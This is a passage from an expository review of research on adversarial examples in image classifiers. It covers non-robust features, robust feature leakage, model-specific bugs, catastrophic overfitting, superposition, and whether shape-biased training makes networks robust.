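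Measured robustness also depends on the attack and the training details. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used AutoAttack at 4/255 to test networks trained on a robust set, and measured a robust accuracy of 12.4%. Without random flipping and cropping of the training pictures, it was 4.3%. The robust set is therefore evidence that the training data affect vulnerability, but training on it is a poor substitute for adversarial training.

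### Why both explanations are partly right

The relabelling experiment supports the version of the coverage explanation in which fragile patterns in the data cause the errors. A second network trained on the perturbations was 63.3% accurate on new photographs, which means that many of the patterns are present in photographs that neither network had seen. If the perturbations had only exploited quirks that the first network picked up by chance from its training pictures, the second network would have learned the same quirks, and they would have been useless on new photographs.

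But a pattern in the data is harmful only if a network relies on it, and two findings fit the shortcut explanation. An adversarially trained network relies on fragile patterns much less than a standard network trained on the same 50,000 photographs. In the fixed-label experiment, the network mostly followed the perturbation even though the visible object predicted every training label.

The original researchers accept this division. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) wrote that they had not meant to present adversarial examples as purely a result of the dataset, and that some fragile patterns might be learnable only by certain network designs. But they maintained that the data play a part, because standard networks with standard training became more robust when only the training pictures changed.

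A simple model from the 2019 paper shows how the data and the training goal interact. Suppose a classifier uses two measurements. The first averages +10 in one class and −10 in the other, with a standard deviation of 10. The second averages +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives 10/100 = 0.1 and 1/0.25 = 4. A typical member of the first class scores 0.1 × 10 + 4 × 1 = 5. An attacker who changes the second measurement from 1 to −1 lowers the score to −3 and reverses the answer. Reversing it through the first measurement would take a change of more than 50.

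The classifier is fragile because it judges a change by how much each measurement normally varies, whereas the attacker's budget counts every unit alike. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, in a slightly simplified version of this problem, adversarial training leaves the averages alone but treats each variance *σ*² as if it were larger:

$$\sigma_r^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

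The number *λ* depends on the budget. With *λ* = 0.5, chosen only for illustration, the variances rise from 100 to 104 and from 0.25 to 2.84, and the weights become 0.096 and 0.35. The same attack now lowers the typical score from 1.31 to 0.61, so the answer stays correct. But accuracy without an attack falls from 99% to about 91%, because the classifier now makes little use of its better measurement.

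A network that ignores fragile patterns gets less information from each photograph, so it should need more photographs to learn equally well. Ilyas and colleagues therefore regard their own result as compatible with the claim by Schmidt and colleagues that robustness needs more data.

Fragile patterns predict the class only on average, and they can indicate the wrong class in a particular photograph. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of unaltered test pictures on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that these features also occur in biomedical images.

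### Leakage of robust features

The high accuracy with random labels may have another cause. A perturbation can't reverse a robust feature, but it can shift one slightly, and a network might learn from that shift. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a robust feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attack can change by 0.1.

With random labels, half the pictures labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs. The attack pushes them all towards "cat", so the robust feature is 1.1 for the cats and −0.9 for the dogs, an average of 0.1. In pictures labelled "dog", the average is −0.1. The feature therefore predicts the label weakly, in the same direction as in real photographs. If the labels are swapped instead, every picture labelled "cat" shows a dog and has a value of −0.9. A network that learned from this feature would classify ordinary cats as dogs and dogs as cats.

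In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured the effect with ten features from a robust linear classifier. Because the features were weighted sums, he could prove that they met his conditions for robustness. He then trained a linear classifier on the relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures using only these features and tested it on ordinary photographs. It scored 23.5% after training with random labels and 6.81% with fixed labels.

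Goh described the first figure as at least 23.5 points out of 88, but 88% is the result for nine-class ImageNet. The matching figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%. Guessing accounts for 10 points of each CIFAR-10 score, so the robust features reached 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance, or about a quarter. That is a minimum, since robust features from a deep network might recover more.

The 6.81% for fixed labels is below chance, so leakage can't explain the full network's 43.7%. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of that accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had included the fixed-label version partly because of the risk of leakage. The fixed-label figures, 43.7% in the original and 33.4% in the replication, are therefore the better evidence, even though they are lower.

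### Mixed features and copied networks

In his other response, Goh pointed out a flaw in the definition of useful, non-robust features. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that fits the definition. An attacker could reverse this feature by changing only the useless part, so the perturbation would contain no real information about the class.

Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the definition allows this, but argued that the fixed-label experiment rules it out as the explanation for their results. If the attack had changed only useless parts, the useful parts would still have matched the visible object. The new network would have linked those parts to the wrong labels and failed on ordinary photographs. Goh accepted that the experiment distinguishes the two kinds of feature, and thought that finding a definition that does so was an open problem.

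Eric Wallace, another of the 2019 commentators, suggested that the second network might simply be copying the first. A network can learn a surprising amount from another network's mistakes. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a moderately accurate network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass "frog". A new network trained on such labels also learns to associate green with frogs, so it can recognise some real frogs even though it has seen only mislabelled pictures.

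They replied that this kind of copying was what they had claimed. The second network can only be copying the features that the first one uses. It can't be copying the weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs. If the copied features did not help to classify real photographs, the second network would not have been accurate.

### Other ways of training

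Li and colleagues questioned how useful the fragile patterns really are. They argued that a real feature should help under many methods of training, not just when a network learns from labels. They tried three methods that learn without labels:

- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same picture.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of a picture.
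- Diffusion training teaches it to remove noise.

They trained networks with each method on a robust and a non-robust version of CIFAR-10, built as in the second experiment of 2019. They then added a linear classifier, trained it with the labels, and tested it on ordinary photographs. Their score is this accuracy divided by the accuracy of the same method trained on ordinary photographs, so a score of 1 would mean no loss of accuracy.

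Under contrastive learning, the robust set scored 0.791, its lowest under any method, and the non-robust set scored 0.433. The non-robust set's lowest score under any method was 0.307. In the original experiment with labels, the two sets were almost equally useful, with accuracies of 85.4% for the robust set and 87.7% for the non-robust set. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training.

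The comparison puts fragile patterns at a disadvantage. Each picture in the non-robust set still looks like the random picture it started from, which is unrelated to its label. Training without labels gives a method nothing to favour a faint pattern over the visible object. The low scores may therefore reflect which features these methods pick up rather than how well the patterns predict the class. The definition used by Ilyas and colleagues requires only that a feature agree with the label.

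Another of their experiments avoids part of this problem. They extracted fragile patterns from a contrastive network, starting from noise instead of photographs. Training on these patterns gave 60.0% accuracy with contrastive learning but only 18.7% with labels. Each way of training seems to favour its own fragile patterns, which is hard to explain if the data alone determine what a network learns.

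Attacks showed a similar divide. They transferred well between three network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. In one test, an attack on the contrastive goal lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, while an attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%. The divide wasn't absolute, since a simplified attack on the contrastive network's outputs lowered accuracy to 33.2%. These results limit the claim that attacks transfer because the patterns are in the data, since the networks also need to have learned in a similar way.

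### An easy feature planted in the data

Nobody can list all the fragile patterns in real photographs, so Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, added one of their own. They gave each CIFAR-10 class a pattern of broad light and dark areas, and added it to every picture of that class:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y)$$

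Here *v*(*y*) is the pattern of +1s and −1s for class *y*, and *β* is its strength. A *β* of 8/255 makes each pixel value 8 steps lighter or darker.

Researchers wanted to explain a failure of the form of adversarial training that takes the least compute, which calculates each attack in a single step. Robust accuracy rises at first, then sometimes drops to zero within a few weight updates, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. With unmodified CIFAR-10 images, it happened at a perturbation budget of 8/255, but not at 4/255 or 6/255.

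The planted patterns could cause it at these smaller budgets too, depending on their strength. Patterns much weaker than the budget had little effect because the network didn't use them, and much stronger ones gave high robust accuracy because an attacker couldn't remove them. Robust accuracy fell to zero when the patterns' strength was close to the budget.

The researchers set the strength to 8/255 and the budget to 6/255, then tested each network on pictures with the right patterns, with no patterns, and with the patterns of other classes. An ordinarily trained network was almost perfect on the first kind, no better than guessing on the second, and almost always wrong on the third. It had learned to use only the planted patterns, not the photographs, much as simplicity bias would predict.

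Adversarial training with many-step attacks produced a network that used both the patterns and the photographs. An attack can weaken a pattern from 8 steps to 2, and the broad light and dark areas in a photograph can hide what is left, so the network needs other evidence from the picture. Single-step training began in the same way, but after about eight passes through the data the network used only the patterns.

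Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues traced the collapse to the way the loss responds to changes in the picture. A single-step attack relies on the loss rising at a constant rate in the direction of the gradient. As the network learned to combine the patterns with the photographs, the loss curved more sharply and no longer rose at a constant rate. The attacks then pointed in meaningless directions and stopped penalising reliance on the patterns, so the network could use them as an easy cue again. Many-step attacks, which recompute the direction at each step, kept the curvature about 100 times lower.

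The collapse did not occur when the researchers first removed from the photographs everything that overlapped with the planted patterns. The network then did not have to combine the two, and the curvature stayed low. The failure therefore required an easy feature, photographs that interfered with it, and attacks too weak to keep the network from depending on it.

A planted pattern is simpler than anything in real photographs, but removing the finest detail from CIFAR-10 pictures with no planted pattern had a related effect and prevented the collapse at 8/255. Single-step training then gave a robust accuracy of 47.0% instead of zero, close to the 49.7% from many-step training on the same pictures. At 16/255, robust accuracy was still zero even with the detail removed.

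## Fooling that neither explanation accounts for

Many perturbations contain real features of a class, since a second network in the relabelling experiments learned to recognise real photographs from them. But Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations without such features, which fool one network but almost never fool a retrained copy of it. Both networks learned from the same pictures and would normally pick up the same shortcuts, so neither a gap in the data nor a shortcut explains why only one fails.

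### Perturbations that fool one network only

An ordinary attack that turns a dog into a plane follows the gradient towards "plane". Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so the attack may make the picture slightly bluer, and other networks would respond to that as well. Nakkiran wanted to remove this shared part. He trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the target, *f*, and ten copies of it, *f*₁ to *f*₁₀, from different random starts. His attack lowers two losses at once:

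$$L(f,\,x+\delta,\,t) \;+\; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

Here *t* is the class the attacker wants and *y* is the true class. The first term pushes the target network towards "plane", and the second keeps the ten copies at "dog". Making the picture bluer would lower the first term but raise the second, so the attacker has to find a change that fools only the target.

Nakkiran tested the finished images on a new ResNet-18 that had not been used in the attack. He then repeated the fixed-label relabelling experiment with both kinds of perturbation. The perturbation budget was 8/255.

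| | Ordinary attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Target network gives the attacker's class | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| New copy gives the attacker's class | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After relabelled training: answers matching the true class | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After relabelled training: answers matching the label paired with the visible object | 40.4% | 75.9% |

The last two rows show results for ordinary test photographs. After training on Nakkiran's pictures, the network had learned only from the visible objects. It had seen cats labelled "deer", so it usually called cats "deer".

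Crawford and colleagues repeated this test. Training on the non-transferable pictures gave 7.8% accuracy on real photographs when the training labels were fixed and 11.3% when they were random. Both results are close to guessing and far below theirs for ordinary perturbations. With random labels, the classifier could learn nothing useful from either the object or the perturbation.

Ilyas and colleagues pointed out in reply that Nakkiran's perturbations did not transfer to other classifiers, and that classifiers trained on the perturbed images did not learn to recognise normal ones. This strengthens the link between transfer and real features.

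Nakkiran also gave an example in which the data contain no fragile patterns. Each picture is all black (−1) or all white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel value, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A classifier that averages the pixels would withstand a change of up to 0.9 in every value. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01, or 1/200 of the distance from black to white, then reversed the network's answer on almost every test picture.

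To fit the wrong labels, the network had to give different answers to nearly identical pictures, so small changes to a picture changed its output sharply. It was still robust after a single pass through the same pictures, so stopping the training early avoided the problem. The wrong labels are a fault in the data, but they are neither a missing kind of picture nor a fragile pattern.

### Measuring the share of model-specific flaws

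Crawford and colleagues wanted to know how often ordinary attacks exploit model-specific flaws, which they call adversarial bugs. For each network they attacked, they trained four copies from different random starts and averaged the copies' probabilities. They then measured how far the attack had moved this average:

$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\bar f(x),\; \bar f(x+\delta)\big)}{\text{average } JS \text{ between ordinary pictures of the two classes}}$$

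*f̄*(*x*) is the copies' average output for picture *x*, and *JS* is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical. The two classes are the picture's original class and the class the attack produced. The result is near 1 when the attack changes the copies' output about as much as substituting a real picture of the other class would. A result near 0 means that the attack barely changes their output, so the flaw is specific to the attacked network.

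Suppose the copies normally give images of cats a 95% probability of "cat" and 5% of "dog", and the reverse for images of dogs. The distance between these two outputs is 0.84. If an attack lowers the copies' probability of "cat" from 95% to 90%, the distance between the outputs before and after the attack is 0.08. Dividing 0.08 by 0.84 gives just under 0.10, so with a cut-off of 0.10 this would count as a model-specific flaw.

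The table shows the results for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The last column is a rough estimate, calculated by subtracting the network's robust accuracy from its 94.1% accuracy on unaltered pictures and multiplying the difference by the share of flaws.

| Budget | Robust accuracy | Flaws as a share of successful attacks | Flaws as a share of all test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 18% |
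| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 36% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 14% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most successful attacks used flaws at the smallest budget, but almost none did at 8/255. Flaws were still available at that budget, since Nakkiran's attack found one for nearly every picture. An ordinary attack follows the gradient, and Crawford and colleagues think that predictive features shape the gradient most strongly. Once the budget is large enough to reverse those features, the attack does so instead of using flaws.

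Adversarial training protected against both weaknesses. At 8/255, flaws accounted for 36.6% of the successful attacks on an adversarially trained network, but far fewer attacks succeeded, so the same rough calculation gives about 10% of all test pictures. The share did not fall to 3.5% until the budget reached 32/255.

### Flips, crops and sharp minima

Randomly altering adversarial images can reveal a model-specific flaw without retrained copies of the network. Crawford and colleagues made ordinary and deliberately non-transferable adversarial examples at a perturbation budget of 16/255, then applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they had used in training. Among the ordinary examples, 95.1% kept the attacker's label and 4.5% returned to the original one. Among the non-transferable examples, 3.9% kept the attacker's label and 85.7% returned to the original. This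 test works only for networks trained with such changes, and its result depends on how strong the changes are.

The reason seems to be that a flaw occupies a very small region around the attacked picture. Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss for the attacker's label while changing the picture in random directions. Around a flaw, the loss rose steeply with even a small change, whereas around an ordinary adversarial example it was about as flat as around a natural photograph.

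They tested this link with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low even after the most harmful small change to the network's weights. At an attack budget of 1/255, it reduced the share of flaws among successful attacks from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. On SVHN, the set of photographed house numbers, the share of flaws at 3/255 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%.

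Other researchers had suggested that sharpness-aware training makes networks learn more robust features. Crawford and colleagues tested this by measuring the smallest change that would manipulate a network's features. On CIFAR-10 it averaged about 3/255 after either ordinary or sharpness-aware training, and about 13/255 after adversarial training. Sharpness-aware training removed many flaws but left the features as fragile as before, and robust accuracy was only 0.7% against changes of up to 5/255. The experiment does not fully explain the link, because sharpness-aware training smooths the loss with respect to the weights, while the sharp minima appear when the picture changes.

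The ensemble measure assumes that retrained copies learn the same features. If every ResNet-50 shared a weakness because of its design, the measure would count that weakness as a feature, even if it had nothing to do with real photographs. It would also count a real pattern as a flaw if only one copy learned it. Crawford and colleagues expect the assumption to fail where copies differ widely in performance, and they think flaws and features probably lie on a continuous scale.

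### Local linearity

The explanation based on sharp minima resembles the first guesses about adversarial examples, which were that deep networks are vulnerable because they overfit and are extremely non-linear. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost like plain weighted sums over short distances, which also makes them easy to train.

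The largest shift an attacker can cause in a weighted sum grows in proportion to its number of inputs, *n*. For a CIFAR-10 picture (*n* = 3,072), with weights of average size 0.05 and changes of up to 8/255 per input, that shift is 4.8. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights are about the same size, the shift from random changes grows with the square root of *n* and is typically about 0.09, which would explain why random noise is much less harmful than a calculated change.

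Goodfellow and colleagues supported the argument by citing the success of their single-step attack, which assumes that the loss changes linearly with the input. A simple linear classifier that misclassified 1.6% of handwritten 3s and 7s misclassified 99% under this attack, which could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range. Local linearity would also explain why images altered to fool one network can fool others, if different networks approximate similar weighted sums.

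Linearity explains how small changes add up, but not why a network gives weight to patterns that small changes can reverse. A weighted sum that measures the brightness of a whole patch is just as linear as one that measures a fine pattern, but it is much harder to reverse. Linearity also doesn't fit model-specific flaws, where the loss is sharply curved.

### Three features in two dimensions

A more recent proposal involves superposition, in which a network stores more features than a layer has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can do this. The networks give each feature a direction, but the directions can't all be at right angles, so each feature slightly affects the readings of others. This is called interference. It does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that most are absent from any one input, because absent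 features can't interfere. Elhage and colleagues also found preliminary evidence linking superposition to adversarial examples.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers to hold the evidence for three classes, cat, dog and ship. It represents each class by a direction, (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (−0.71, 0.71) for ship. The layer multiplies each direction by the evidence for its class and adds the results to get its two numbers. The network then scores a class by multiplying each of these numbers by the matching number in the class's direction and adding the products.

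A picture with one unit of ship evidence and nothing else gives scores of −0.71 for cat, 0.71 for dog and 1 for ship. The answer is right, although ship evidence has leaked into the other two scores. An attacker can use that leak on a picture of a cat:

| | Cat | Dog | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the attack | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Scores before the attack | 1.00 | 0.70 | −0.21 |
| Evidence after the attack | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
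| Scores after the attack | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.01 |

After the attack, the picture still has the most evidence for "cat", but the network answers "dog". The faint ship evidence lowered the cat score by 0.08 and raised the dog score by 0.08, which reversed their order. With three dimensions, each class could have its own dimension, and the scores would equal the evidence. The attacker could then get the answer "dog" only by making the evidence for "dog" the strongest, which would also change the right answer.

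Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, proved which change is most effective in networks of this kind when the budget limits the combined size of the changes:

$$\delta_i \;\propto\; v_i \cdot (v_{\text{target}} - v_{\text{source}})$$

Here *v_i* is the direction of feature *i*, and ∝ means "in proportion to". In the example, the formula gives −1 for cat, +1 for dog and +1.41 for ship, so the attack changes the ship evidence most. If the ship direction were (0.71, 0.71), it would give zero for ship, because ship evidence would raise the cat and dog scores equally. The arrangement of the directions therefore matters as well as their number.

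### Experiments on toy networks

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the causal link between superposition and vulnerability in both directions. Their toy network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and then tries to reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature appeared, since networks store more features when the features are rarer. As the number of stored features per dimension rose, attacks generally damaged the reconstruction more, though vulnerability dipped when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

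They then trained the same kind of network on a mixture of ordinary and attacked lists. This adversarial training reduced superposition. On average, features interfered with each other about twice as strongly in a non-robust network as in a robust one.

Neither intervention changes only superposition. Making features rarer also changes the data, although Gorton and Lewis expected this change to make the networks more robust, if anything. Adversarial training also changes the training goal, and it often made networks more robust than expected from their level of superposition. The amount of superposition therefore can't be the whole cause of fooling, even in these experiments.

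Stevinson and colleagues used a toy classifier that must name the class with the most evidence. With a two-dimensional layer, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. The extra classes alone don't explain the fall, because a five-dimensional layer gave 87.2% for ten classes. The attacks that the projected gradient method found also pointed close to the direction the formula predicts, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random directions score about 0.

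### Superposition in image classifiers

The evidence from real classifiers is weaker because nobody has a list of their features. Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's signals by combining a few directions from a long list. They reasoned that more superposition should make the signals harder to rebuild. In four versions of ResNet-18 for ImageNet, the autoencoder generally made smaller errors on the more robust networks. This suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition, but they could not change superposition directly in a real network to test whether this changed its robustness.

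They also found that attacked pictures activated more of the autoencoder's features. In the last group of layers, the average number of active features rose from 126 for ordinary pictures to 351 under a many-step attack. An attack through interference would produce this increase, but other kinds of attack might too.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can increase superposition. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted the features in use. If *p_i* is feature *i*'s share of the total signal, the effective number of features is

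$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

Two features with equal shares give *F* = 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give 1.38. Dividing *F* by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition.

On two-class tasks with small pictures, adversarial training as much as doubled the effective number of features. On ten-class tasks, it reduced the number by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their features, while late layers ended up with as many as four times their original number. If vulnerability always came from superposition, making a network more robust should not have increased superposition.

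The two ResNet-18 results may be compatible. Gorton and Lewis studied networks that separate 1,000 ImageNet classes, and Bereska and colleagues found that a reduction is more likely on harder tasks. The two measures also differ, and each depends on how well the autoencoder works. Bereska and colleagues left open whether superposition causes vulnerability.

Stevinson and colleagues came closest to an intervention on a real classifier. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer and varied its width. For each successful attack on CIFAR-10, they used the directions of the classes to predict how the perturbation would affect the scores of the eight classes not involved in the attack. The correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, and 0.16 when it had ten.

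But widening the layer did not make the classifier robust. Under an attack with a budget of 2/255, accuracy was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten. Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, so the attack success rate was about 80% for the narrow layer and 85% for the wide one. Interference between classes influenced how the attacks worked, but giving that layer a dimension for every class did not make them less successful. Superposition may have remained in earlier layers, where the experiment did not control it. Stevinson and colleagues concluded that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

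### A rival to non-robust features, or a way of storing them

The feature account of Ilyas and colleagues and superposition can both be true, because the first is about which patterns in photographs predict the class and the second is about how a network stores the patterns it has learned. In the feature account, a non-robust feature is fragile in itself, whereas under superposition a feature that would be hard to reverse on its own can become fragile because many others interfere with it.

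*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) combines the two accounts. Elimadi used the toy network of Gorton and Lewis but made 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 weak, using the weak ones to represent non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested. An ordinarily trained network kept all 100 features at two of those levels. Elimadi concluded that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing non-robust features, which leaves the network fewer features to store.

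The result is clear partly because of how Elimadi built the features. The weak ones never exceed 0.2, while the attack could change the input by a tenth of the average size of the whole input, or roughly 0.9 or more. An attacker could therefore erase several weak features at once, and leaving them out of the reconstruction added little error. The network also had no classes to predict, so the experiment could not test whether the dropped features were useful in Ilyas and colleagues' sense.

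Superposition can also produce transferable attacks and model-specific flaws. In the toy classifier of Stevinson and colleagues, when the evidence for the classes was independent, each network had a different arrangement of directions, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence was strongly correlated, the networks had nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. An attack that also fools retrained copies may therefore exploit interference that all the networks share because of the data, and the measure of Crawford and colleagues would count this as the use of a feature.

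## Does training for shape or removing a shortcut make classifiers robust?

If networks are easy to fool because they rely on texture, colour or background, training that breaks this reliance should make them harder to fool. Such training has often helped against common corruptions, such as noise, fog and compression. But training for shape does not reliably protect networks against wrong colours, and the attempts described here have not shown protection against imperceptible perturbations of the sizes usually tested.

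### Stylised pictures

In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The objects largely kept their shapes, but their textures no longer predicted the class. The researchers checked this with a network limited to small patches of each image. On ordinary photographs, its five best guesses included the correct class 70.0% of the time. When it was trained and tested on the stylised pictures, this fell to 10.0%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 trained and tested on the same pictures reached 79.0%.

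Training on stylised pictures raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The network also became more accurate under noise, contrast changes and most other distortions, although it had not trained on any of them. Blur was the exception, perhaps because stylising the pictures added fine detail and the network learned to rely on sharp edges.

Training only on stylised pictures lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both stylised and ordinary pictures kept it at 74.6%. On a benchmark of 15 image corruptions, this mixed training improved results for 13 and lowered the overall error score from 76.7 to 69.3.

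Geirhos told The Register (*Object-recognition AI*) that the network trained on stylised images was still susceptible to adversarial examples, and that "unfortunately a shape bias is not a solution" to them.

### Is shape the reason for the improvement?

Stylised training encourages a network to use shape, but it also exposes the network to far more varied pictures. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) concludes that stylised pictures help mainly because they are a strong form of augmentation (training on altered copies), and that the higher shape bias is mostly a by-product.

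*Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) compares networks trained on differently altered pictures. Networks with a higher shape bias were usually more robust to changes of style but less robust to noise. Geirhos and colleagues had found the opposite for noise, where training on stylised pictures raised a network's shape bias and also made it more robust. Shape bias alone is therefore a poor guide to how robust a network will be to corruptions.

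Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, tried to encourage networks to use shape by changing the loss instead of the pictures. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with one of two extra penalties. The first penalised the early layers for responding differently to a picture and a blurred copy of it. The second encouraged similar internal signals for pictures of the same class.

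Average accuracy across 19 corruptions was 68.3% after ordinary training, 68.6% with the blur penalty and 69.1% with the class penalty. The blur penalty raised accuracy on blurred pictures by 1.9 points and lowered it on noisy ones by the same amount, so the network may have learned only to tolerate blur. The class penalty raised accuracy on unaltered pictures by 1.4 points, more than on corrupted ones. Ranabhat and colleagues tried no adversarial attacks and did not measure shape bias, so their small gains are weak evidence about whether shape makes a network robust.

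### The developmental visual diet

Infants see the world as blurred, low in contrast and short of colour. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested whether networks would benefit from a similar start. They collected measurements of human vision from birth to the age of 25 and altered the training pictures to match. Each pass through the training set stood for one, two or four months of life, depending on the version. The program made three changes:

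- **Blur.** The width of the blur depends on visual acuity. For a picture 224 pixels wide, the formula gives about 9 pixels for 20/600 vision and 0.3 pixels for normal 20/20 vision.
- **Contrast.** The program breaks the picture down into waves of brightness and deletes those below a threshold. The threshold falls to zero as contrast sensitivity matures.
- **Colour.** The program mixes the picture with its greyscale version. At 40% colour sensitivity, a red pixel with values of 200, 50 and 50 becomes a duller 137, 77 and 77.

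The researchers tested all the networks on normal, sharp pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million photographs had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. The mildest version of the diet produced a shape bias of 70% and an accuracy of 65.0%. A balanced version raised shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, and the strongest version reached a shape bias of 90%.

Most of the increase came from the contrast schedule. Contrast alone gave a shape bias of 73%, blur alone gave 41%, and all three schedules together gave 85%. Adding the colour schedule to blur raised shape bias only from 41% to 44%. The tests did not include recoloured pictures, so they don't show whether the diet reduces reliance on colour.

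The order of the pictures also affected shape bias. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the simulated ages, shape bias was lower for most of training. The range of alterations was the same, so a lack of suitable pictures can't explain the difference. A separate test used scenes containing hidden abstract shapes, such as the outline of an animal formed by buildings. The model trained on the strongest version of the diet recognised 36.2% of the shapes, compared with 8.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 14.3% for one trained on stylised pictures.

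The balanced version was also more accurate on corrupted images. At high severities, its accuracy was about twice that of the ordinary network under noise, blur and weather effects, and three to four times as high under compression and similar damage. Some of these tests resemble the training, which included blur, and JPEG compression also discards weak waves. The gains under noise and weather effects are therefore better evidence of general improvement.

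Under the strongest projected gradient attack in the study, accuracy was 39% with the diet and 11% without it. But that attack could change each pixel's brightness by at most 0.001 of the full range, about a quarter of one brightness step, and rounding the picture to whole brightness values would erase the change. The usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 is about 16 times larger. Lu and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, and their "black-box attacks" were random noise, which doesn't search for a harmful change.

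They also compared the balanced diet with adversarial training at budgets of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. The adversarially trained networks did well against calculated attacks. The diet was about twice as accurate under severe salt-and-pepper noise, and it matched or beat adversarial training on most corruptions other than compression. Adversarial training also took 4.6 times as long. The diet is a plausible alternative for handling corruptions, but the attacks tested were too weak to show that it could replace adversarial training as a defence against attacks.

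### Learning edges from an event camera

An event camera records only changes in brightness, so its output contains edges but no colour. Kihara and colleagues took a network that other researchers had trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs shown on a monitor. They used this network as the "teacher" in a technique called distillation. They trained the "student", an ordinary ResNet-34, on the colour photographs to predict the right class and to give probabilities similar to the teacher's.

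The researchers compared the student with other versions of ResNet-34, including one whose teacher had learned from computer-drawn edge maps. In the table, accuracy on recoloured pictures is an average over ten hue rotations, including zero. The last column gives the average accuracy over budgets from zero to 1/255, calculated from Kihara and colleagues' figures for the area under each network's accuracy curve.

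| Training | Unaltered pictures | Recoloured pictures | Shape bias | Projected gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 61.8% | 21% | 16% |
| Event-camera teacher | 69.7% | 65.4% | 38% | 23% |
| Edge-map teacher | 71.1% | 66.1% | 27% | 19% |
| Stylised and ordinary pictures | 72.2% | 62.3% | 43% | 17% |
| Added random noise | 74.4% | 62.6% | 26% | 29% |
| Adversarial training | 66.0% | 50.6% | 57% | 61% |

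Stylised training doubled shape bias but hardly improved accuracy on recoloured pictures. Learning from the edge-map teacher, which had seen no colour, improved that accuracy more but raised shape bias much less. The improvement on recoloured pictures came from the teacher's lack of exposure to colour rather than from a stronger preference for shape over texture.

Adversarial training gave by far the best protection against attacks but the worst results on recoloured pictures. Kihara and colleagues suggest that suppressing fine texture may make a network rely more on colour, which would fit the earlier evidence from coloured borders.

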